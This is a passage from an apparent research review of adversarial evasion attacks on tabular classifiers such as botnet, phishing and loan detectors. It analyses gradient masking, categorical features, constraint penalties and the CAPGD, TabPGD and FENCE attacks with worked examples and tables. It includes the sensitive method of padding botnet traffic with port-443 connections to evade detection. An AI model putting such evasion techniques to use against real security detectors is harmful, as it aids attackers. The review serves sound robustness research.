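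The evidence from other datasets is mixed. Mahmood and colleagues had far more empty bubbles than marked ones but balanced the two classes during training and still got zero gradients, so imbalanced training isn't required to produce them. A milder imbalance than CTU's doesn't necessarily stop a gradient attack, since CAPGD works well against TabNet on WiDS, where only 8.6% of patients are in the minority class. High accuracy alone doesn't stop one either. The phishing models classify 92% to 94% of the attacked rows correctly, and CAPGD still works on them. None of these datasets is both as imbalanced and as easy to classify as CTU, so the combination remains untested.

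After Mahmood and colleagues added ambiguous marks to the training set, ResNet-20, one of the ballot networks, had zero gradients on 23 of 500 marked bubbles and 156 of 500 empty ones, down from 500 each. But they also cut its learning rate by a factor of 200 and trained it for 300 passes through the data instead of 20, so the added marks may not have caused the drop. SimpleCNN still had zero gradients on 498 of its 500 marked bubbles.

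Two results on CTU suggest that saturated probabilities are not the whole explanation. In 2021, plain PGD fooled an older CTU network on every row, which it could not have done without usable gradients. MOEVA, which ranks its candidates partly by the model's output, evaded TabNet on almost every row within 50 generations. If TabNet's output had rounded to the same number for every candidate, MOEVA could have succeeded only by chance. Neither result is decisive, because the 2021 network had a different architecture and MOEVA's random changes can be large enough to leave a flat region.

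### Flat parts inside tabular networks

A logit loss fixes only the first factor, the error. If the logit is flat, so that ∇ₓz is zero, changing the loss does not help. Several common components of tabular networks can flatten the logit. The CTU results include no measurements of this, so the following failures are plausible there but unconfirmed.

STG's gates are fixed once training ends. A closed gate makes the gradient for its feature exactly zero, but changing that feature also has no effect on the output, so this is real robustness to changes in that column, not gradient masking. This account also fits the results on the phishing, loan and patient data, where STG kept the highest robust accuracy of the five architectures under both CAPGD and MOEVA. But closed gates can't explain the TabNet result, because the search succeeded there.

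TabNet's attention masks fit the TabNet result better, because they depend on the record. At each of several steps, TabNet scores the features and converts the scores into weights with a function called sparsemax, which can give a weight of exactly zero. If two features score 1.5 and 0.2, sparsemax gives weights of 1 and 0, while the more common softmax function would give 0.79 and 0.21. The sparsemax weights don't change until the scores are less than 1 apart. When a feature's weight is zero, a small change to it may have no effect, while a large change elsewhere in the record can switch the mask and make that feature matter. A search can make such a change in one jump. However, because TabNet computes its masks from the record, a masked feature usually still has some gradient through the mask computation. CAPGD also did very well against TabNet on the other three tables, so if the masks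 block gradients, they do so only on CTU.

RLN's penalties drive most of its weights towards zero. If all the weights on a feature reach zero, the feature has no effect. If they are only small, the slope is small too, and rescaling the gradient compensates for that. Neither case explains the CTU result well, because MOEVA eventually evaded RLN on every row and the attack with rescaled gradients still failed. On the loan data, CAPGD reduced RLN's accuracy to 0.2%, so the penalties don't protect RLN in general.

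Binned inputs block gradients in any model that uses them. Suppose a detector replaces the number of bytes in a connection with one of ten ranges, and one range runs from 10,000 to 15,000. A change from 12,000 to 12,001 has no effect, while a change to 15,001 may alter the prediction. As in a decision tree, the slope of the prediction with respect to the byte count is zero everywhere except at the boundaries, where it doesn't exist. Quantile scaling, which replaces a value with its rank in the training data, is less harmful because it has a slope between the smallest and largest training values, though usually none beyond them. Both are common ways of preparing tabular data, but the published description of the CTU models mentions neither.

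### Slopes that point the wrong way

An attack can also follow a large gradient to a point where it gets stuck. The standard example comes from research on image defences. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained networks to give similar logits to an image and its attacked copy, and reported that accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, rose from 1.5% to 27.9%. But according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), PGD got past the defence when given enough steps. The defence's loss surface was bumpier than that of ordinary models and had small gradients near the starting point.

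*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) studied the variants Kannan and colleagues had proposed that need less computation. One of them, logit squeezing, penalises large logits to discourage over-confidence. On handwritten digits, PGD with its default 40 small steps left a squeezed network with 70.6% accuracy. With 200 steps, each about 20 times as long, accuracy fell to 39.0%, and with 10,000 random restarts it fell to 5.0%. For some images, only a few of the restarts found an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues had seen the opposite a year earlier, when the final losses from different starting points clustered tightly.

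Mosbach and colleagues also tried SPSA, which estimates the slope from queries to the model instead of computing the gradient, but a single run still left the squeezed network with 54.1% accuracy. SPSA also moves in small steps, so a bumpy surface can trap it too. The original method did better than its variants on the digits. Even after 10,000 restarts, one paired network kept 88.9% accuracy, about as much as a network with standard adversarial training. A network can therefore have a distorted loss surface and still have some real robustness.

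On CTU, CAPGD took ten steps from each of two starting points. That would not have been enough to expose logit squeezing, so a bumpy loss surface could still explain the TabNet result. Running CAPGD with more restarts would test this and take little compute.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes another way a gradient can mislead an attack. The margin loss is the difference between two logits, so its gradient is the sum of two parts, which may point in opposite directions. In the paper's toy example, an input at 0 can move as far as −2 or +2. The true class's logit has the steeper slope, so the attack moves the input to +2, where the model still classifies it correctly. The adversarial examples lie towards −2, the direction given by the other logit's slope. The paper's attack therefore follows the gradient of one logit at a time for the first 20 steps and that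 of the full margin loss for the remaining 80.

This attack lowered the accuracy of six of 17 defended image models by over two points more than the best of four earlier attacks did. Ma and colleagues trace part of the problem to label smoothing, a routine training technique that replaces labels of 0 and 1 with softer values. An otherwise undefended network trained with label smoothing had 10.9% accuracy under PGD and 0% under their attack. Without label smoothing, PGD alone reduced accuracy to 0%, so the technique can make a model look slightly robust when it isn't.

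Combining several attacks largely closes the gap. AutoAttack, a combination of gradient and search attacks that is now the usual benchmark for images, came within half a point of Ma and colleagues' own combined attack on every model they compared. The gap remains for single attacks. Yu and colleagues' 2025 comparison included MMA, one of the six affected defences. Their corrected loss fixes the arithmetic but not the direction of the gradient, and 100 steps of PGD with this loss left an MMA-trained model with 47.1% accuracy, compared with 39.8% under AutoAttack.

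This kind of imbalance can affect only tabular networks with two outputs, because a single-logit detector has no second logit. But the constraint penalties in CPGD and CAPGD create a similar weakness. The first step has no penalties because the original record is valid, but later steps may incur them. Rescaling the total gradient doesn't strengthen the classification part relative to the penalties, and if the model's error is around 10⁻⁹, a single broken constraint can outweigh the classification part. The failure of the rescaled 2023 attack is therefore weaker evidence against tiny gradients as the cause than the same failure by plain PGD would be.

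## Categorical and integer features

A gradient can lead to a value that no record can hold, even when it is large and points in the right direction. For example, a neural network that takes the number of open connections as an input can compute an output for 3.2 connections, but a real record has to move from 3 to 2 or 4. The gradient at 3 describes only tiny changes, and the slope may change over a whole step. Categorical features are harder still, because there are no values between two network protocols such as TCP and UDP.

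Neural networks need numeric inputs, so engineers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. If the protocols are TCP, UDP and ICMP, a TCP record becomes (1, 0, 0). The gradient then has an entry for each column, as if each could take any value.

### Gains lost in rounding

Suppose a detector computes its score for malice from the three protocol columns:

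$$z = 2c_1 - c_2 + c_3 - 1$$

A TCP record, encoded as (1, 0, 0), scores 1, so the detector flags it. The gradient of the score is (2, −1, 1), so the attacker lowers the first column and raises the second. At (0.6, 0.4, 0) the score is −0.2 and the detector no longer flags the record. But a connection can't be 60% TCP, so the attacker rounds to the category with the largest entry, which returns the record to (1, 0, 0) and its score to 1. A complete swap to UDP would have scored −2, so the attack failed because of the rounding, even though the gradient pointed to a category that works.

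More steps help only if the perturbation budget is large enough. Rounding gives UDP only once the second entry exceeds the first. The two entries are first equal at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is a Euclidean distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the original point. With any smaller budget, rounding restores the original category regardless of the gradient. Under the maximum norm, the threshold is 0.5.

Rounding to integers disrupts an attack more when the column has a narrow range. It moves a count by at most 0.00005 of its range if the count runs from 0 to 10,000, but by up to a sixth if it runs from 0 to 3. Spreading the budget over many columns makes this worse. A Euclidean budget of 0.5, divided equally among the 432 columns that an attacker can change in CTU, moves each by 0.024 of its range, and rounding cancels that move in any integer column with a range of 20 or less. A search that concentrates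 the budget on a few columns avoids this loss. But packet and byte counts usually have much wider ranges, so rounding probably explains little of the CTU result.

Dyrmishi and colleagues list rounding, clipping and projection as common ways to keep values valid, but the effect of rounding also depends on when the attacker does it. If the attacker rounds only at the end, five steps of 0.2 can raise a count from 3 to 4, but the attack passes through records that cannot exist. Rounding after every step keeps the record valid but can prevent the count from changing, because 3.2 is rounded back to 3 each time.

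### Categorical columns that did not move

TabAttackBench (He and colleagues) measured how many columns each attack changed. The census dataset Adult has six numerical columns and 99 categorical ones, which come from one-hot encoding eight categorical features. On the neural networks for Adult and COMPAS, four of the five gradient attacks changed at most 1% of the categorical columns. The paper concludes that these attacks favour numerical features.

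A missing gradient is a more likely explanation, at least for the two of these attacks that use sign steps. A sign step moves every column with a non-zero gradient by the same amount, so it cannot favour one type over another. The gradients for the categorical columns were therefore probably exactly zero. This happens when a network converts the columns to a category number and uses that number to look up a learned vector, because the lookup has no derivative. Logistic regression uses the columns directly, and the sign attacks on it changed 40% to 52% of them. One would expect about half if the software keeps every entry between 0 and 1, because many steps would push a 0 down or a 1 up and so have no effect.

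PGD was the exception, changing about half of the categorical columns on the networks as well. He et al. attribute this to its projection step, but its random start would produce the same figure without the gradient. The count also includes columns that only move from 0 to 0.1, so it doesn't show that PGD swapped half of the categories.

### The cost of a swap

Changing (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0) lowers one column by 1 and raises another by 1, so the Euclidean distance is

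$$\sqrt{(-1)^2 + 1^2} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

A budget of 0.5 or 1 therefore rules out every swap, while a budget of 5 allows up to 12 if nothing else changes. Flipping a yes-or-no feature in a single 0/1 column is a change of 1, which also exceeds a budget of 0.5.

The measured size of a change to a categorical feature depends on the encoding. If an engineer codes TCP, UDP and ICMP as 0, 0.5 and 1 in one column, changing TCP to UDP is a distance of 0.5 and changing TCP to ICMP is a distance of 1, although the order of the three is arbitrary. Counting the number of changed features avoids this problem because every swap counts as one change.

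It is unclear how far the √2 calculation applies to the experiments with CAPGD and MOEVA, because Simonetto and colleagues don't explain how they measure a swap. They mention one-hot encoding only for the Lending Club loans, where it expands the table to 47 input columns. In their TabularBench software library, CAPGD takes a scaler as well as a norm and a budget. This suggests that it measures distance on rescaled columns, but doesn't show how it treats categories. The library's default budget, 8/255 under the maximum norm, is borrowed from image research and would also rule out every swap on 0/1 columns.

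If the loan experiments did use plain 0/1 distances, no attack could change a loan's categorical features at ε = 0.5, and the reported robust accuracies reflect changes to numeric features only. That limit would apply to MOEVA as much as to CAPGD, because the evaluator checks the distance of every output, so it cannot explain a gap between gradient and search attacks. It is even less relevant to CTU, whose columns are described as totals of packets, bytes and connection times, not categories. Integers alone don't stop CAPGD either, since it did well on the phishing dataset, which contains many counts, such as the length of an address.

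LowProFool, one of the attacks that failed on CTU, weights each feature by its correlation with the label. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) notes that this restricts the attack to numerical features.

### Estimating a jump from a slope

An attacker can also use the gradient only to rank complete swaps. For a swap from category a to category b, the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

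$$L(x_{a \to b}) - L(x) \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_a}$$

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible swap. Testing the swaps directly takes one query each, which is 22,040 queries for a record with 20 features and 1,103 possible values per feature. HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers, uses such estimates to choose which character to replace.

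The estimate is accurate when the slope stays nearly constant over the whole jump. For the score in the protocol example, it predicts a change of −1 − 2 = −3, which is exactly right because the score is linear. It can be badly wrong when two features interact. Suppose u is 1 if the attacker swaps TCP for UDP, v is 1 if the attacker swaps the service from web browsing to DNS, the system that looks up web addresses, and the score is

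$$z = 1 + 0.5u + 0.5v - 3uv$$

The original record scores 1. Either swap alone raises the score to 1.5, but both together lower it to −1, because DNS queries over UDP are common in legitimate traffic. The gradient at the original record is (0.5, 0.5), so the gradient estimate of the score after both swaps is 2. A gradient attack starting from this record therefore stays there, as does a greedy search that makes one swap at a time and keeps only improvements. A search that tries pairs of swaps finds the adversarial example immediately.

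A different starting point can also help. The slope for u is 0.5 − 3v, which is negative when v exceeds 1/6, and the slope for v is likewise negative when u exceeds 1/6. If a random start puts both values above 1/6, the gradient leads towards the double swap, provided the budget allows it.

### Replacing categories with probabilities

Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*, avoid fractional categories by optimising the probability of choosing each one. For every feature i, their attack keeps a distribution πᵢ over the possible categories. It then adjusts all the distributions together to maximise

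$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi}\left[L(f(x'), y)\right] - \lambda\left[\sum_i -\log \pi_i(x_i) - \zeta\right]^+$$

The first term is the average loss over records drawn from the distributions. The second penalises distributions that change too many features. In it, πᵢ(xᵢ) is the probability of keeping the original category, ζ is an allowance, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the plus sign means that a negative value counts as zero. If each of 20 features keeps its category with probability 0.9, the expected number of changes is 2 and the sum in the penalty is 2.1. The sum is a worse estimate of the number of changes when a swap is very likely. A feature that keeps its category with probability 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, although it can change only once.

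Drawing a category is a discrete step with no derivative, so during optimisation the attack uses the Gumbel-softmax instead. This adds random noise to the log-probabilities and converts the result into a nearly one-hot vector that is differentiable. At the end, the attack draws 100 records, which contain whole categories and need no rounding, and checks whether the model misclassifies any that stay within the allowed number of changes. In the protocol and service example, if each swap started with a 30% probability, raising either probability would already lower the expected score.

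Xu and colleagues compared this with attacks that work in two stages, a design they trace to several earlier papers, including one by Bao and colleagues. The first stage selects the most influential features, either by testing changes to them or by the size of their gradients. The second tries replacements for the selected features, either greedily or in every combination. The table gives success rates in percent, with average running times in seconds in brackets, for an intrusion-detection dataset with 20 features and a gene dataset with 60 features of five values each:

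| Dataset and changes allowed | Gradient-guided greedy | Greedy | All combinations | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion, 1 | 41.5 (2) | 66.1 (35) | 66.1 (39) | 67.6 (14) |
| Intrusion, 2 | 63.7 (2) | 71.3 (38) | 81.2 (2,028) | 80.5 (14) |
| Intrusion, 5 | 82.4 (5) | 91.2 (43) | over 10 hours | 96.6 (15) |
| Genes, 5 | 80.5 (0.04) | 83.7 (0.9) | 92.6 (8) | 92.9 (3) |

With one change allowed on the intrusion data, choosing the feature by its gradient does almost 25 points worse than choosing it by testing. Evidently, the slope at the original record doesn't reliably predict which feature matters most. With two changes, trying all combinations adds another ten points over greedy search, as expected if some records need a pair of changes that don't work one at a time. The probabilistic attack also relies on gradients, but it nearly matches the full search in under 1% of the time.

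The "all combinations" search covers only the features selected in the first stage. On a third dataset, of news articles, the probabilistic attack succeeded on 46.3% of inputs with one change, compared with 41.2% for this search. A search that tried every single change should almost never have the lower success rate, so this baseline is weaker than an exhaustive search. All three datasets are purely categorical, and the method as published cannot change numerical columns alongside the categories.

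*Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) handles numerical and categorical features together. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of continuous numbers and reconstructs the record from them. The attack changes these numbers, so a single continuous move can affect both types of feature. It aims to produce records that are statistically indistinguishable from real ones. The reconstruction still has to settle on a category, so a small move may leave the category unchanged or switch it abruptly.

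### Whole swaps at every step

TabPGD, the attack at the centre of *CaFA*, adapts PGD to mixed tables without a second network. Ben-Tov and colleagues start it from a random valid record near the original, and each iteration then does the following:

1. It computes the gradient and moves each numerical column by a fixed fraction of that column's range.
2. It rounds integer columns to the nearest whole number.
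3. For each categorical feature, it adds the new gradient to a running total and selects the category with the largest total.
4. It returns any numerical value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value, and stops if the model now misclassifies the record.

The running total lets small gradients add up until they are large enough to trigger a complete swap. The next gradient is then computed on a record with whole categories, so it reflects the swap's actual effect. The distance budget covers only numerical columns, which removes the √2 problem but leaves the number of swaps unlimited. An extension therefore reruns the attack up to 30 times, each time freezing the feature that contributes least.

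The published algorithm does not accumulate fractional changes to integer features from one step to the next. With the published settings, each step covers 1/3,000 of a column's range, or about nine days for an age column that spans 73 years. Rounding to the nearest year would cancel every such step, so most integer columns can change only at the random start, unless the software does accumulate the steps.

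Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the attack on standard neural networks for three datasets: phishing sites, customers of a bank, and Adult. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of records that the network misclassified after the attack. The second is the percentage that also satisfied rules between columns mined from the training data, which these versions of the attacks did not use:

| Dataset | PGD | TabPGD | TabPGD, fewer features | MoEvA2 |
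|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 100 / 0.3 | 99.8 / 19.3 | 94.0 / 47.4 | 53.6 / 38.7 |
| Bank | 100 / 4.9 | 77.1 / 9.9 | 78.1 / 16.0 | 20.7 / 8.4 |
| Adult | 100 / 3.5 | 86.6 / 16.3 | 87.5 / 20.4 | 53.0 / 18.4 |

PGD's perfect scores mean little because it ignored feature types and had a very large budget of 100. The Adult result is the most informative because all 13 features in this version of the dataset are categorical or integer, and TabPGD still fooled the network on 86.6% of records. Discrete features alone therefore do not stop a gradient attack that handles them properly. The comparison with MoEvA2 (the original name of MOEVA) is less clear because the two attacks had different distance limits.

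TabNet represents each category as a learned vector, so Ben-Tov and colleagues move that vector along the gradient and then select the category whose vector is nearest. The version of their attack that changes fewer features fooled TabNet on 52.5% to 83.7% of records, compared with 21.0% to 56.9% for MoEvA2. When the records also had to satisfy the mined rules, MoEvA2 had a slightly higher success rate on two of the three datasets.

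In one test on a real phishing site, the full attack changed three features: the address became one character longer and had one fewer digit, and the page gained a function for sending email. Ben-Tov and colleagues edited the site to match, hiding the email function in code that never runs, and the detector no longer recognised it as phishing. Adding that function flips a yes-or-no feature. If the feature is coded as 0 or 1, the flip alone is a Euclidean distance of 1, so a budget of 0.5 would have excluded this adversarial example.

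## Constraints that tie features together

A record can be impossible even if every column holds a permitted value. Suppose a table has a column for the bytes sent on each port and another for the total. The total must equal the sum over the ports, so changing only one of these columns makes the record invalid. Each linear equation like this confines the valid records to a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. Changing a single feature in the equation, even slightly, moves the record off that surface.

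The CTU rules that Simonetto and colleagues name are inequalities, which leave more room for changes than equalities do, but a record often starts at the limit. An attacker can't lower a connection count below its original value, so every record starts at the limit for every such count. If ten counts change at random, each as likely to fall as to rise, the chance that none falls is 1 in 1,024. The cap of 1,500 bytes per packet also ties the byte and packet columns together. On a port with no traffic, the packets, bytes and duration are all zero, so adding bytes without packets describes impossible traffic.

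The gradient is a poor guide here because each of its entries describes a change to one feature with all the others held fixed. If the constraints are linear equations, an attack can simply remove the part of the gradient that points off the surface where they hold. For example, if the loss rises by 0.6 per unit of one port's bytes and doesn't depend on the total, the valid direction raises both equally. The loss then rises by 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, per unit of distance, which is 29% less but still usable. CPGD and CAPGD instead add the constraints to the loss.

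### Penalties in the loss

CPGD tries to maximise a penalised loss, which is the model's loss minus a penalty for each constraint ω in the list Ω:

$$L'(x) = L(x, y) - \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega)$$

A penalty is zero when the record satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues gave a translation for each type of rule:

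| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(0, a − b) |
| a < b | max(0, a − b + τ), where τ is tiny |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| a is one of several listed values | the distance to the nearest listed value |
| A and B | the sum of the two penalties |
| A or B | the smaller of the two penalties |

For example, Simonetto and colleagues give a rule for the loan data that a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts. A record with 12 open accounts and 10 total accounts exceeds the limit by 2, so its penalty is 2.

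The port example shows how such an attack can go wrong. Let p be the change in one port's bytes and s the change in the total, on the same scale, so a change is valid when s = p. The loss starts at 0.45 and rises by 0.6 per unit of p. The detector misses the record once the loss exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because the probability of malice is then below one half. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 1 takes sign steps of 0.5:

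| Record | p | s | Loss | Penalty | Penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| After step 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| After step 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Both raised together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

At the start, the penalty is zero and software normally treats its slope as zero too, so the first step raises only p. This raises the loss by 0.3 but adds a penalty of 0.5. The penalised loss now has a slope of 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 for p and +1 for s, so the second step lowers p and raises s. That step overshoots, and the third reverses it. The attack keeps alternating between two invalid records, both worse than the start, and finally returns the original record. Yet raising both features by 0.5 would evade the detector with no penalty.

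The joint move is also longer, at 0.71 instead of 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, the relation does make the record safer, because p and s could each rise by only 0.35, the loss would reach 0.66, and the detector would still flag the record.

Smaller steps can break the cycle. If the attacker halves the step size after step 3, the next step lands on p = s = 0.25, a valid record with a loss of 0.60. Further halvings can take the attack past the threshold.

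The scale of the penalty also matters. If the attacker multiplies the penalty in this example by a weight below 0.3, the record with the highest penalised loss is always invalid. If the weight is very large, the model's loss hardly affects the direction of the step. The published formula gives every penalty a weight of 1, while *CaFA* ran CPGD with a weight of 0.1.

A single weight also doesn't suit every constraint, because each penalty is measured in the units of its column. When an attack lowers the 10,000 loan to 9,500 and leaves the instalment unchanged, the instalment is 16.61 too high. Used as a penalty, 16.61 would far outweigh a loss below 1. If the instalment column were rescaled from a range of 1,500 to a range of 1, the same error would be only about 0.01.

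The 2021 experiments suggest that penalties can handle a few relations better than hundreds. On the loan network, with ten relations, plain PGD fooled the model on 22.20% of records but produced no valid records. CPGD fooled it almost as often, on 22.03%, satisfied the constraints on 61.68%, and did both on 9.85%. On CTU, with 360 relations, the penalties made misclassification much rarer and still produced no valid records. But the two datasets differ in many other ways.

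In the same work, Simonetto and colleagues also added constraints as a defence. For pairs of influential features, they created a yes-or-no column that is 1 when exactly one of the two values is at or above its training average, and retrained the network with these columns. An attacker who pushes one value past its average must now flip the new column too, and the rule behind it has no useful gradient. CPGD's success rate on the loans fell from 9.85% to zero. The success rate of the genetic search, MoEvA2, also fell, from 97.48% to 80.43% on the loans and from 100% to zero on CTU. Extra relations can therefore defeat both kinds of attack, though some of the drop may reflect real robustness because the networks were retrained.

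### CAPGD step by step

CAPGD keeps CPGD's penalised loss but changes how the attack maximises it. Simonetto and colleagues suspected four weaknesses in CPGD: it follows a fixed schedule of step sizes, does not adjust when progress stalls, does not check constraints between steps, and starts from a single point.

The schedule was a serious problem in the 2024 comparison. For step k out of K, CPGD uses

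$$\eta^{(k)} = \varepsilon \times 10^{-\left(1 + \lfloor k / \lfloor K/7 \rfloor \rfloor\right)}$$

In a run of 1,000 steps, as in 2021, the attack takes 142 steps at each size before dividing the size by ten. In a run of ten steps, ⌊K/7⌋ is 1, so each step is a tenth of the one before, starting with 0.1ε, 0.01ε and 0.001ε. If the attack rescales the gradient to length 1, all ten steps cover only 11% of the distance budget. This probably explains some of CPGD's poor results in 2024, but not its failure on CTU in 2021, when it had up to 2,000 steps.

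CAPGD starts with a much larger step, η = 2ε, and runs twice, once from the original record and once from a random point inside the budget. The random start reduces the risk of getting stuck near a local optimum surrounded by invalid records. In each iteration, the attack then does the following:

1. It computes the gradient of the penalised loss, takes a step of size η, and projects the result back inside the budget. Call this point z.
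2. It moves three quarters of the way from the current record to z and adds a quarter of its previous move. This is momentum, which smooths out zigzags. It then projects again.
3. It repairs the record. Wherever a constraint defines a feature by an equation, it recalculates that feature from the others.
4. It stores the record if its penalised loss is the highest so far.
5. At certain checkpoints, it decides whether to halve η.

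As a formula, the second and third operations are

$$x^{(k+1)} = R_{\Omega}\left(\Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right)\right)$$

where R is the repair and Π the projection. With ten iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The attack halves η if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the penalised loss. At the first checkpoint, this means that all three steps must have raised it. The attack also halves η if it kept the step size at the last checkpoint and has found no better record since.

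CAPGD returns the stored record, which may be invalid or even correctly classified. A misclassified record that slightly breaks one rule can have a higher penalised loss than a valid adversarial example found earlier, and would replace it.

Repair solves the port example at once. The first step raises p to 0.5, the repair sets s to 0.5 as well, and the record evades the detector. But repair has limits:

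- It covers only equations. It can't fix a packet that is too large or a connection count that has fallen, so for those CAPGD relies on the penalties.
- It comes after the projection, so it can push a record outside the budget. With ε = 0.5, raising p by 0.5 is allowed, but the repaired record is 0.71 away. The version of CAPGD in the TabularBench library has a margin setting, 0.05 by default, that may be meant to leave some room.
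- It works in one direction. Suppose the detector responds to the total and not to the port. Each step raises s, the repair resets it to the sum over the ports, and the record never moves. An attack that substituted the equation into the model before computing the gradient would avoid this, because the slope for the total would then count towards every port.

The publications give different formulas for the step. The 2024 formula multiplies η by the raw gradient. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) uses the gradient's sign instead, as the original CPGD did in 2021. Two details cast doubt on both formulas for the CTU runs. The first step is 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, which makes sense only if the direction has a fixed length. CAPGD's options in TabularBench also have the same names as those in the standard code for APGD,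 which takes sign steps under the maximum norm and rescales the gradient to length 1 under the Euclidean norm. If CAPGD inherited that behaviour, small gradients alone don't explain its failure on CTU.

### What each component adds

Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD with one component removed at a time. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over the five models for each dataset, so a higher figure means a weaker attack:

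| Version | URL | LCLD | WiDS | CTU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAPGD | 34.3 | 18.3 | 47.3 | 95.9 |
| No repair between steps | 34.3 | 30.3 | 47.3 | 95.9 |
| No start from the original record | 37.2 | 27.5 | 53.2 | 95.9 |
| No random start | 37.4 | 22.8 | 51.2 | 95.9 |
| No adaptive step size | 47.9 | 23.2 | 63.3 | 95.9 |

On the phishing and intensive-care data, the adaptive step size matters most. The biggest single effect is for TabNet on WiDS, where removing the adaptive step size raises robust accuracy from 10.2% to 42.3%.

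Repair helps the attack only on the loan data, where removing it raises TabNet's robust accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%. This fits its design, since the loan data include equations such as the repayment formula, while the phishing constraints are inequalities and if-then rules, which repair does not address. The loan figures may understate repair's effect, because TabularBench has a separate setting for a final repair, which may have stayed on in the version tested without repair. The attack was not tested without momentum.

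The benefit of using two starting points is clearest for TabNet on the loan data. Robust accuracy is 33.1% without the run that starts from the original record, and 10.8% without the run that starts from a random point. The original record satisfies every constraint, but a random point nearby probably breaks several, so the attack has to use some of its ten steps to get back to valid records.

The CTU column is simply the average clean accuracy, because no version succeeded there.

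### Changing whole families of features

*FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019), by the two researchers who built the CTU table, is the main evidence that gradient attacks can succeed on it. Their attack used the gradient to choose a feature and then changed every feature tied to it, a group the researchers call a family. In CTU, each port has its own family, which includes the total, smallest and largest number of bytes per connection, the same figures for packets and duration, and the numbers of TCP and UDP connections.

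Each iteration of the attack goes roughly as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the malicious logit and finds the changeable feature with the largest entry. This determines the port.
2. It adds a fixed number of connections on that port, choosing TCP, UDP or both by the signs of their gradients.
3. It changes the number of packets sent according to that feature's gradient.
4. It adjusts the bytes and duration to stay within the range that this number of packets permits, and updates the smallest and largest values per connection.
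5. If the record is now outside the distance budget, it halves the change in packets and tries again.

The record therefore satisfies the family's rules after every iteration, with no penalty terms to balance. Using the logit also avoids saturated probabilities, which can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish.

The target was a standard network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It detected 397 of 407 botnet rows, and the attack succeeded on 99% of them at a Euclidean distance of 16. At distances above 10, the attack never needed more than 12 new connections. In the published example, the attacker adds 12 TCP connections on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, with packets of 1,292 bytes, below the 1,500-byte limit. Since the attacker only adds traffic, the botnet's existing activity can continue unchanged.

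Chernikova and Oprea also ran two baselines that kept the family updates but used less of the gradient. One picked features at random, and the other also chose the size of the change at random. Both did poorly on CTU, so valid updates alone don't explain the attack's success on that dataset. Valid updates explain more of the success on a second dataset, of internet domains contacted from a company's network. There, the full attack succeeded on 98.3% of malicious domains at distance 20, compared with 91.7% with random features and 57% when the sizes were random too.

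The domain data also show why it matters when dependent features are corrected. An attack that ignores the constraints tends to find misclassifications that depend on violating them, so correcting the features afterwards often undoes the attack. The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack reached 98% success by ignoring the constraints. One of its records had a single computer making 233.56 connections, but an average of 59.94 connections per computer. When Chernikova and Oprea corrected the dependent features after this attack, only 2 of 412 records were still misclassified. PGD followed by a solver had failed in the same way on CTU.

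### How far the FENCE result carries over

FENCE and the later studies appear to use the same data. Chernikova and Oprea count 3,869 botnet rows and 194,259 legitimate ones, which add up to the 198,128 rows that Simonetto and colleagues report, and both test sets contain about 407 botnet rows. If the tables are identical, the 0.74% share of botnet traffic applies only to the test rows. The training set would then contain about 3,460 botnet rows (2.4%), rather than the roughly 1,060 it would have at a 0.74% share.

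However, FENCE's target was an ordinary fully connected network, like the one that plain PGD fooled on every row in 2021 with invalid records. There are no FENCE results for TabNet or the other four architectures in the 2024 comparison. FENCE also enforces its own rules, so its records might break some of the 360 constraints in the later work.

The distances probably aren't comparable either. The attacker can change 432 of the 756 features, or about 25 per port. If every feature ran from 0 to 1, changing one port's features within that range could move a record by at most √25, or 5. At a distance of 8, FENCE's attack lowered the detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random botnet row above a random legitimate one, only from 0.98 to 0.93. At 12 the AUC had dropped to 0.12, and beyond that distance the attack changed only one port on average. Changing one port couldn't move a record that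 far on a scale from 0 to 1, so FENCE probably measured distance in other units, such as standard deviations. A distance of 16 in those units may be much more or much less than 32 times the later budget of 0.5.

FENCE shows that a gradient attack can find valid evasions on this 756-feature representation if it moves tied features together, so neither the number of features nor the relations between them are enough to prevent this. It does not show whether a family-based attack would find any against TabNet at ε = 0.5, where valid adversarial examples are known to exist. Running FENCE's updates on the five later models, with the later scaling and constraints, would answer this. If the attack succeeded on TabNet, CAPGD's failure there would probably be due to how it handles constraints, although the change from cross-entropy to a logit loss would have to be tested separately.

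### Projecting onto rules mined from data

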